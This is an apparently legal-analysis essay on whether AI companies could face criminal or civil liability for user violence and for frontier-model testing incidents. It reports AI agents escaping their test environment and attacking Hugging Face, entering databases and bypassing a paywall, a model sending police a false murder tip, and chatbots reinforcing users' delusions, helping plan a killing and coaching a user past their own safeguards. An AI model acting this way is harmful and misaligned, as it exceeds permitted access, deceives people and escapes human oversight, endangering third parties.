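OpenAI has used similar arguments in the civil cases. In September 2026 it asked the federal court to dismiss Joshi's suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. In October it moved to dismiss three suits over the attack, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to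 Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi responded in October that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Her emphasis on conduct seems wise, because a company's decision to run a service without human reviewers is not obviously speech, while its chatbot's answer to a question about guns might be. But her complaint attacks both, and a judge could let one part proceed without the other.

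Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. A federal judge in Florida considered the question in a suit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that she rejected the free-speech argument, though she said only that she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE supported an appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes civil liability, like government regulation, as a possible threat to First Amendment rights, and FIRE would presumably be more worried by the threat of a manslaughter conviction.

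Joshi also expects OpenAI to invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. She replies that ChatGPT creates its own answers. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue both that someone else provided those answers and that they are OpenAI's own speech.

### What lawyers expect

Most of the lawyers who have discussed such a prosecution think it would be difficult. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said it would probably need overwhelming internal documents showing that the company knew of the risk and did not take it seriously enough. Brandon Garrett of Duke University stressed the heavy burden of proof and argued that occasional prosecutions are no substitute for clear rules. Both spoke to Collins for *Could AI creators finally face criminal charges for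 crimes committed*, which also reports that experts consider negligence or recklessness the most likely basis for a charge and that such offences are usually misdemeanours. In Florida, culpable negligence that causes injury is a misdemeanour, but manslaughter by culpable negligence is a felony.

Just Security rates developers' risk of prosecution as low. It notes that Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said in 2025 that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for other people's crimes if they had no criminal intent. He was talking about digital currencies, and his remarks do not bind Florida. They also concern intent, which manslaughter by culpable negligence does not require.

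On the evidence made public so far, a murder charge would probably fail, and a manslaughter charge would depend on documents that nobody outside the investigation has seen. Uthmeier may have doubts about the existing law himself, because in September he said he would push for new penalties for chatbot companies whose products assist crimes (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*).

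## Tumbler Ridge and the private lawsuits over killings by users

Eight months before Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, OpenAI employees read her conversations with ChatGPT and considered telling the police. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI read the conversations of Phoenix Ikner, the suspect in the Florida State University shooting. Tumbler Ridge may therefore offer the strongest case so far that people at an AI company knew about a particular dangerous user. Survivors, bereaved families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI.

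### What OpenAI's staff saw

In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse-detection system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to contact the police. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation reported by The Standard. Some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

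O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, defended that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that, from what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral to the police. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a page by the victims' law firm, adds that OpenAI told a newspaper too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

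Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using the service. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was eighteen, shot her mother and her eleven-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

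### Who decided not to call the police

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and thirty people who were at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed their own suits on 2 September. They accuse the company of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. British Columbia sued on 21 September. It wants money for a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

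The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the RCMP. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the September suits also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part and said public relations played no role.

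| What happened | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| Its system flagged the account and employees reviewed it | Agrees |
| Investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police | Says it considered a referral, but that the account did not meet its threshold |
| Executives overruled them to protect the company's image | Denies it |
| The company banned the account without telling the police | Agrees |
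| Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account | Agrees, but says it learned this only after the shooting |

The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which is how lawyers plead something they believe but cannot yet prove. British Columbia relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

If the plaintiffs are right, the executive who blocked the call behaved somewhat like Edwin Clancy, the resort president who stopped a drunk student's friends from calling the police. Under a rule like Pennsylvania's section 307, the executive's seniority would matter, because a dozen worried investigators are probably too junior for their knowledge to make the company guilty. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. That identifies him as a senior manager responsible for the process, but does not show that he knew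 about this account.

### OpenAI's threshold and the legal test

A reviewer could honestly conclude that Van Rootselaar was not about to attack anyone and still be reckless. Suppose he thought there was a one in twenty chance that she would shoot somebody within a year. He would be following OpenAI's rule if he didn't call the police, because an attack was neither imminent nor likely. But he would also know of a risk that most people would call substantial. Recklessness does not require the danger to be imminent, so O'Leary's explanation doesn't rule it out.

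The risk must also be unjustifiable, and OpenAI has a better answer on this point. It responded to the danger by closing the account. It also had to consider the privacy of users who write violent things and never hurt anyone, and a visit from armed police can itself go badly. But calling the police about one account that a dozen people had already discussed would have taken the company almost no effort.

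O'Leary wrote in her letter, sixteen days after the shooting, that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. The company made them more flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June. Judges usually exclude evidence that a company fixed a problem after an accident when plaintiffs offer it to prove fault. But the letter is damaging because OpenAI seems to have started changing its criteria before this attack. A prosecutor would want to know whether anyone suggested checking the accounts OpenAI had already banned and, if so, who rejected the idea.

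The reviewers may also have had the Florida State University shooting in mind, which took place two months before they discussed Van Rootselaar. OpenAI has said it contacted the police about the suspect's account after the shooting. If the reviewers knew about that, they would find it harder to say they regarded violent conversations as mere fantasy.

### Murder, manslaughter or negligence

Pennsylvania's courts have no jurisdiction over Tumbler Ridge, but the state's legal definitions are useful for ranking the competing accounts by culpability. If the reviewers sincerely thought Van Rootselaar was fantasising, they were negligent at worst. If a senior manager accepted the investigators' warning that she was a credible threat and blocked the call to spare the company embarrassment, he had the state of mind required for involuntary manslaughter.

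Even on the plaintiffs' account, OpenAI's conduct probably falls short of the malice in *Malone*. A credible threat eight months before an attack may indicate a risk well below the extremely high one that malice requires. OpenAI also cut off Van Rootselaar's access, or thought it had, whereas Malone kept pulling the trigger. A murder charge would be more plausible if an executive had read a plan that gave a date for the attack, known that Van Rootselaar was armed and left her account running because she was a paying customer, but nobody has alleged that.

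A manslaughter charge would face two other obstacles. Failing to call the police is an omission, so prosecutors would have to identify a legal duty to act. The closest California precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the state's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the victim. The court based that duty on the relationship between therapist and patient. A civil judge might extend it to a company whose chatbot discusses a user's mental health with her for months, but a criminal judge would be far more reluctant, because people are entitled to know what the criminal law requires before they act.

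Prosecutors could instead rely on the help that ChatGPT gave. Mother Jones reported this autumn that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar on an ammunition device she had made and on getting round its own safeguards, according to The Canadian Press. Which account she was using matters a great deal, because reviewers may have read conversations from her first account, but OpenAI says nobody there knew about the second until after the eight people had been killed.

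The other obstacle is causation in fact. Officers might have visited Van Rootselaar in the summer of 2025, found no grounds to act and left. That possibility would be a bigger problem for a prosecutor than for the families, because criminal cases have a higher standard of proof.

### The prospect of a Canadian prosecution

Hitchins (2026) reported in *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation* that the RCMP's investigation of the shooting remained "active and ongoing" in July 2026. No Canadian police force or prosecutor appears to have announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Canada could probably try the company, because its courts accept cases with a real and substantial link to the country.

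The mental element would also be easier to prove under Canadian law than under Pennsylvania's. Criminal negligence causing death requires "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's lives, but Canadian judges assess this mainly by how far the defendant fell below the standard of a reasonable person. *When AI Kills*, an article published by the Canadian technology-law clinic CIPPIC, explains that a company commits a crime of negligence if the responsible senior officer departs markedly from the standard of care. Section 22.1 of the Criminal Code also lets prosecutors combine the conduct of several employees, which would help them prosecute a company whose staff each handled one part of a decision.

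Canadian companies have pleaded guilty to this crime, including Detour Gold, after cyanide killed a worker at its mine, and Metron Construction, after an overloaded platform collapsed. But both were employers with clear duties to keep their own workplaces safe, and neither case involved a deliberate killing.

CIPPIC suggests that Canadian prosecutors might hesitate to charge an AI company for fear of discouraging innovation. It sees the same reluctance in the American decision to prosecute Rafaela Vasquez but not Uber. That is possible, but the prosecutor who declined to charge Uber never explained why.

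### Adams and Gates

It is much less clear what OpenAI knew in the case of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in Connecticut and then killed himself. Her heirs are suing the company. Their law firm, Edelson PC, calls the suit the first to accuse OpenAI of causing a homicide, and alleges that ChatGPT "validated and amplified his paranoid delusions" over months of conversation. The firm says it has pressed OpenAI to disclose what the company knew and when, but does not claim that any employee had read the son's conversations.

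The public evidence concerns a general danger, and on that evidence OpenAI was at most negligent towards Adams. The offence could be manslaughter if documents showed that managers knew their model was making delusional users dangerous to the people around them and kept it running unchanged. Knowing that the model flattered its users would not be enough. Murder under *Malone* would require evidence that the managers recognised an extremely high risk of death or serious injury, and most deluded people never attack anyone.

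In one respect, Adams's heirs have a better argument than the Tumbler Ridge families. They allege that ChatGPT helped create her son's motive for killing her, which makes it harder for OpenAI to describe the killing as his independent choice. Courts have long been less willing to find that an act breaks the chain of causation when the person was not acting freely. The heirs would still have to show that the son would not have become violent without ChatGPT.

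James Gates of North Carolina survived an attempt on his life. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports his allegation that ChatGPT reinforced his wife's false belief that he was abusive and would leave her penniless, then gave her a "personalized plan" for killing him. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) says he was poisoned in 2025 and has brought nine claims against OpenAI and Altman.

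Because Gates lived, nobody can be guilty of homicide. A prosecutor also could not use *Malone* to support a charge of attempted murder, since an attempt requires an intention to kill. Pennsylvania's nearest equivalent is aggravated assault, which includes recklessly causing serious injury with extreme indifference to human life and carries up to twenty years. Reckless endangerment would need less proof. But both crimes require awareness of the risk, and the published accounts do not suggest that anyone at OpenAI saw the wife's messages. If her requests were as explicit as Gates alleges, the company's failure to detect them is good evidence of negligence, but it does not suggest that anyone saw them and ignored them.

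A company can learn about a user from someone else's complaint, without searching for him. In one stalking case, a woman suing as Jane Doe says that she sent OpenAI an abuse notice about a man who was using ChatGPT, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that he later faced four felony charges, for bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If he had killed Doe after that notice, a prosecutor could have used her warning much as prosecutors used the neighbours' complaints against Marjorie Knoller.

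| Case | General knowledge | Knowledge of this user | Grade on that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's account | Some users plan violence | Staff read the messages and saw no credible, imminent plan | Negligence, unless they recognised a substantial longer-term risk |
| Tumbler Ridge, plaintiffs' account | The same | Staff warned of a credible threat and executives overruled them | Manslaughter, if the prosecution proves a duty or culpable act, and causation |
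| Adams | The model could reinforce delusions | None shown | Negligence |
| Gates | Some users seek help with crimes | None shown | Negligence, but no homicide |

General knowledge is more useful to a prosecutor when it concerns a specific fault that managers could have fixed. An engineer learns much more about a service from tests showing that it drops its safeguards whenever a user claims to be writing fiction than from knowing that some of its users will be murderers.

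### What the lawsuits could give a prosecutor

In American civil suits, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could use it to obtain the reviewers' messages, the referral rules in force in June 2025 and the name of whoever made the decision. In the Adams suit, the important documents would be safety tests, complaints about other delusional users and records of the decision to release the model.

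An investigator's email saying "this person is going to hurt someone" would be useful evidence even if he was guessing, because it would show that the manager who opened it had been warned. An employee who fears prosecution can refuse to testify, but a company has no such right and must produce its records. It can still withhold confidential legal advice, which could matter here because OpenAI's legal department helps set the standards for referrals.

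Prosecutors can also subpoena evidence, as Florida's investigation shows, but they have to know what to ask for. Private lawyers have the time and the financial incentive to find out. Their lawsuits also make evidence public. In September British Columbia's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in San Francisco ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for the material on weapons and explosives.

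OpenAI had argued for secrecy partly because of the RCMP's investigation, but Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of private electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, plaintiffs will find it easier to get chat logs from AI companies. Her decision was about access to evidence and did not address whether OpenAI was at fault.

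In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge victims' suits, arguing that courts in British Columbia are better placed to judge questions about local police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also said that most witnesses and records are there. That is probably true of evidence about Van Rootselaar's life, but the people who decided not to report her presumably worked in California. Moving the cases to British Columbia would also limit what the plaintiffs could learn, since lawyers there can usually question only one representative of an opposing company before trial. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

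### How many suits are pending

By 4 September 2026, OpenAI faced more than fifty lawsuits over deaths, injuries and psychological harm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Thirty-seven came from Tumbler Ridge. Many of the others concern users who killed or harmed themselves, so the number of separate killings of third parties is still small. Nobody appears to have published an exact total since.

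Gates filed his suit on 14 October in San Francisco's state court, along with three other people whom the advocacy group Tech Justice Law represents. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the group had already helped bring a dozen cases in California's state courts. Many of those are now in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, and the group expects the new ones to join them. Coordination puts similar cases from different courts before one judge, who can settle common disputes about evidence once. The cases remain separate, so one plaintiff's victory does not decide another's claim. The Tumbler Ridge suits are in federal court, outside that proceeding.

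### Why a civil result would not decide guilt

A jury could find OpenAI negligent over Tumbler Ridge without deciding that anyone at the company recognised the danger. A verdict for the plaintiffs on aiding and abetting would be more useful to a prosecutor, because California law requires that the helper actually knew about the specific wrong. But a criminal jury would still have to hear the evidence again and apply the stricter standard of proof.

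A win for OpenAI would not protect it from prosecution either. The state is not a party to the families' suits, so their loss would not bind it. This is even clearer if the judge sends the suits to Canada, since she would not have considered who was at fault.

Companies often settle without admitting anything, for reasons that have little to do with guilt, such as the cost of a trial. A settlement can end the families' own claims, but it cannot prevent prosecutors from bringing charges. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said in September that OpenAI had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). If the two sides do settle, the plaintiffs' lawyers will stop questioning witnesses, and prosecutors who want to know who, if anyone, overruled the investigators will have to find out for themselves.

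## Frontier models: danger spread over many people

Prosecutors cannot charge anyone with homicide until somebody has died. Critics of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, want the law to apply sooner, because they fear an accident that could kill thousands of people or even everyone. Reckless endangerment seems to fit, because the offence doesn't require that anyone be hurt. In 2026, a series of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic gave prosecutors real facts to apply it to.

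### Agents that left their test environments

An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, such as writing and running code, instead of only answering questions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

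More incidents soon came to light. Lawyers for four advocacy groups listed several in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government health database and tried to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library. A model made by Anthropic had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic's Claude had got past a paywall to see Georgia's vote-count data. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. Many may be trivial, but OpenAI has told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

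Fifteen state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, wrote to OpenAI in August. They asked it to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group. In the letter, the Iowa Attorney General criticised OpenAI for never confirming that its test environment was in fact isolated.

On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, and it resumed training on 1 October. Bonta had served a subpoena the day before. He complains that the company has handed over little except public information, blog posts and redacted messages, as reported in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

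### Was anybody in danger of death?

On the public evidence, these incidents probably did not put anyone in danger of death. An attack on Hugging Face can cost people money and expose their data, but patients and drivers do not depend on it to stay alive. The Australian database was a portal for health statistics, so breaking into it was unlikely to change anyone's treatment. The false murder tip comes closest to physical danger, because a tip like that could send armed officers to an innocent person's door, but it is hard to describe one false tip as putting someone in danger of death.

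Prosecutors in Pennsylvania would point out that the state's offence of reckless endangerment covers conduct that "places or may place" someone in danger. Suppose the agents had instead entered a hospital's network and switched off the alarms in intensive care. The patients would have been in danger of death even if a nurse had noticed immediately and nobody was hurt, and the charge would be plausible.

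Pennsylvania courts have read reckless endangerment fairly strictly. In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), the Superior Court held that merely pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not enough, because the danger has to be real. In *Commonwealth v. Mastromatteo* (1998), it held that driving while intoxicated is not reckless endangerment by itself. Prosecutors also need tangible signs of unsafe driving, such as swerving, even though intoxicated drivers are known to crash more often.

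*Mastromatteo* would be a serious obstacle in a case about AI testing. A prosecutor could easily show that testing hacking agents is risky, as drunk driving is. She would also need the equivalent of the swerve, which might be evidence that the agents had reached, or were about to reach, a system that somebody's life depended on. If OpenAI still has not disclosed every incident, as Bonta alleges, that evidence might exist, but none is public.

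Bonta's account of OpenAI's state of mind is ambiguous. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had got out. Employees who ignored the signs may have been reckless, but any who missed them were negligent at worst, and Pennsylvania's endangerment offence does not cover negligence. Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which leaves open what anyone at OpenAI realised.

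OpenAI's underlying conduct was deliberate. Bonta says that it removes safeguards from its models while it trains and experiments on them. There can be a good reason to do this, because testers need to see how a model behaves without safeguards to learn how dangerous it could become. But that reason depends on the test environment being secure, and after July OpenAI could no longer assume that it was. If it repeated the test in the same environment and the agents then disabled a hospital's alarms, its managers would find it much harder to deny that they knew of the risk.

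### The states that sued over danger

Three states have made civil claims about these dangers, and those claims do not require proof that anyone nearly died. In June the Florida Department of Legal Affairs asked a court to end what it called a public nuisance and accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of "reckless and willful" conduct. On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

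Uthmeier's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly supported slowing down and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The argument is clever but weaker than it seems, because an executive who would welcome a limit on every AI company has not agreed to stop alone while his competitors carry on.

Iowa sued OpenAI on 14 October, the same day as seven other states. Most of the claims in those suits concern misleading statements about safety and the treatment of children, but Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix report. This count is unusual because it concerns OpenAI's conduct in its own laboratory, whereas most of the other claims concern its public statements and products.

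California's suit, filed on 16 November, is the most relevant to danger spread over many people because Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, as well as of unfair competition. Lawyers traditionally used public nuisance claims against things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, even if some suffer more than others. Bonta therefore doesn't have to find a particular person whose life was at risk, whereas a prosecutor bringing an endangerment charge probably would.

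He wants OpenAI to remove the danger and give up its gains from the unlawful conduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts a very large number of violations. Public nuisance is also a misdemeanour under California's Penal Code, but this suit is civil.

A victory for any of these states could make a later prosecution easier, though it would not show that OpenAI was criminally reckless. If a judge ordered OpenAI to secure its test environment, and a manager who had read the order then ran a test in an unsecured one, the manager could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ordered OpenAI to halt development.

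### Two hypothetical risks

An AI company's decisions can expose a very large number of people to a very small risk each. Two hypothetical cases, with invented figures, show how hard it is to compare this kind of risk with the one Malone created.

*Hypothetical one: the everyday danger.* A billion people use an AI system. In any year, each of them has a 1 in 500 million chance of killing somebody because of it. A billion divided by 500 million is two, so the developer should expect two deaths a year. If the users' risks are independent of one another, the chance that nobody dies is

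(1 − 1/500,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ e^−2 ≈ 13.5 per cent.

The chance of at least one death is therefore about 86 per cent, well above the sixty per cent in *Malone*.

*Hypothetical two: the rare catastrophe.* A developer runs an experiment that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. That is ten expected deaths, five times as many as in a year of the everyday danger, but the experiment will almost certainly kill no one.

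| | Everyday danger | Rare catastrophe | Malone's three pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 2 a year | 10 | 0.6 at most |
| Chance of at least one death | 86% | 0.01% | 60% at most |
| Average risk to each person exposed | 1 in 4 billion a year | 1 in 800 million | 60% at most |

The last row assumes that all eight billion people on Earth are equally exposed to the two AI risks. The everyday danger looks worst if a court considers the chance that at least one person will die, the rare catastrophe if it considers expected deaths, and Malone, by far, if it considers the danger to any one person.

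The 86 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on how many users and how much time one includes. The same system has about a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a death in a single day. A rival system with a million users could be fifty times as dangerous per user and still have less than a 10 per cent chance of causing a death in a year. The safer company would look worse because it has more users. Splitting it into a thousand smaller companies would lower the figure for each one without protecting anyone.

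Chief Justice Maxey added up three trigger pulls by one person, in one sitting, with the gun against one boy's side. A year of conversations with a billion people is much harder to treat as a single act.

The rare catastrophe causes the opposite problem. Murder in Pennsylvania requires an extremely high risk of death or serious injury, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 is far below that. Read literally, the rule would prevent a murder conviction even if the experiment went wrong and 100,000 people died.

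Involuntary manslaughter would be easier to prove, because the risk only has to be "substantial and unjustifiable". Under the Model Penal Code, a jury judges this partly by the nature of the risk and the purpose of the conduct. If the developer ran the experiment to win a bet, a jury would surely reject the excuse that harm was unlikely. If the experiment was the only way to finish a vaccine that would save a million lives, a jury might accept the same odds.

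### Expecting deaths without knowing the victims

Kenneth Simons, an American legal scholar, examined a similar problem in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A builder who takes on a big enough project can be almost certain that some workers will be killed or badly hurt, however careful he is. The law normally lets him build anyway. But if he lowers a steel beam onto a man he knows is standing underneath, he is a murderer. Simons calls the builder's general expectation statistical knowledge and contrasts it with individualized knowledge, which concerns a particular victim.

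The American Law Institute's third *Restatement* of tort law makes a similar distinction. A person who knows that his conduct is substantially certain to cause harm may count as intending it, but the *Restatement* would limit this to cases where he knows the harm will fall on a particular victim, or on someone in a small class of people in a localized area.

On this view, the developer whose system poses the everyday danger does not knowingly kill anyone, and would not even if the chance of a death rose from 86 to 99.9 per cent. Otherwise every large carmaker and electricity company would be guilty of murder every year. Max Feinberg, who sold poisonous fuel to a small group of drinkers in one district of Philadelphia, came much closer to knowingly killing. He may not have known which of his customers would die, but he knew who they were and that they were going to drink the fuel.

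Simons's distinction does not settle whether the developer was reckless, because recklessness requires only awareness of a risk, and a manager who expects two deaths a year is aware of one. The remaining question is whether running the risk was justified, which depends on what the manager could have done to reduce it. If a cheap safeguard would have prevented one of the two deaths, the prosecution should concentrate on that death. The 86 per cent figure would add little, since it would be about the same even if nothing could have prevented the deaths.

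Each offence calls for a different measure of risk. For murder, a court should look at the probability of death or serious injury that a particular decision created. For manslaughter, the expected number of deaths is more useful because it can be weighed against the reasons for taking the risk. Reckless endangerment concerns danger to people who were actually exposed, and it would be strange to hold that a 1 in 800 million risk made everyone on Earth a victim of the crime.

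### Do published risk estimates prove recklessness?

Prosecutors normally struggle to show that a company's leaders knew about a danger, but AI executives have discussed the danger in public for years. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups used those statements in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a California court to stop the companies from developing new models.

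The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. They also cite a filing Anthropic made that week to prepare for selling shares to the public, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

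These statements are strong evidence that the executives think AI is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that they were reckless in any particular decision. Amodei was estimating how AI as a whole will turn out, which also depends on other companies, governments and people who misuse the technology. A prosecutor would have to show how much danger a single experiment or release added, and that Amodei knew it. "Really, really badly" could also describe outcomes in which few people die.

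The share document is even weaker evidence. American securities law requires companies to tell investors about significant risks, so lawyers include almost everything that could go wrong. Altman's remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world dates from 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT was released. It can't show what he thought of a model that OpenAI tested in July 2026.

Bonta quotes a more immediate warning from some of OpenAI's current and former employees, who see a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That warning is still general. It would be far more damaging if one of them had warned a manager about a particular test and given a reason to think the test environment would fail.

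Awareness of a risk is also not enough to make an AI company reckless. Like a surgeon, the company can knowingly take a risk if it has a good reason and takes care.

### Safety frameworks as evidence

AI companies would point to their safety frameworks as proof of that care. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which tests it will run, how much danger it will accept and what precautions it will take above that level. Following a sensible framework is good evidence of care, but a company that ignores one creates good evidence against itself, because it had already worked out what precautions the danger required. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous, robust monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for.

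Breaking an internal rule is not automatically reckless. A company may promise more than reasonable care requires, and judges who treated every broken promise as proof of a crime would encourage companies to promise less. Recklessness depends on who knew the monitoring was missing and why they went ahead without it. A manager who approved the tests after reading that the monitors were not working is at serious risk of conviction, while one who wrongly believed they were working has a good defence.

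If a company shelved a model it was about to release because the model did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, that would be better evidence of care than a written policy. Delaying a product is expensive, so the decision would show that the company's safety standards can sometimes override its commercial plans.

But shelving a release removes only the dangers of releasing the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that the public could not use. If the company kept its shelved model for internal work and the model later escaped, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew exactly what to expect from the failed tests.

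The failed tests would also set a standard for later models. If the company released a successor that contributed to a death, prosecutors would ask for its results on the same tests. Much better results would help the company, but similar results and a decision to release the model anyway would be some of the best evidence for the prosecution.

### The danger of punishing candour

If prosecutors can use public warnings to prove awareness, executives have a reason to stop giving them. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models, and one chief executive says there is a 25 per cent chance of disaster while the other calls such talk science fiction. Prosecuting only the honest one would be perverse, and it would leave the public and regulators with less information about the danger.

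In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly to the detriment of paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Less than two months later, the advocacy groups sued the same companies, along with Meta, for failing to stop. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors but lets each company slow down by itself, so the two suits conflict less than they appear to. Still, an executive who reads both might well decide to say nothing about risk in public.

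The problem is real but smaller in a criminal court than it first appears. General public warnings are weak evidence of recklessness, so an executive who gives one adds little to the case against himself. The evidence that would convict him is specific and usually private, such as a failed test, an engineer's email or a proposed safeguard that he rejected. He cannot get rid of that evidence by keeping quiet in interviews, and he will look worse if he gives a reassuring interview after reading a report of a lethal fault.

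The incentive to run fewer tests and write less down is more worrying. Prosecutors could reduce it by focusing on companies that found a danger and carried on, and declining to charge those that responded sensibly.

### The comparison with Russian roulette

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette with all of humanity. *Malone* was about a real game of Russian roulette, so his comparison is worth taking literally.

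Some of the comparison with Malone fits uncomfortably well. Malone pointed the gun at someone else, and most of the people AI might kill did not choose to build it. William Long at least told Malone to go ahead, while nobody asked the public whether to take the risk. Amodei's 25 per cent is also higher than the one in five chance that Malone's gun would fire on the first pull. If Amodei meant that each new Anthropic model had a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone, it would be very hard to argue that releasing one was not extremely reckless.

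AI companies can make a strong argument from the benefits of AI. Malone gained nothing from the game except excitement, but even Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, accepts that AI could produce scientific breakthroughs and help doctors diagnose disease. A jury has to consider those benefits before it can call a risk unjustifiable.

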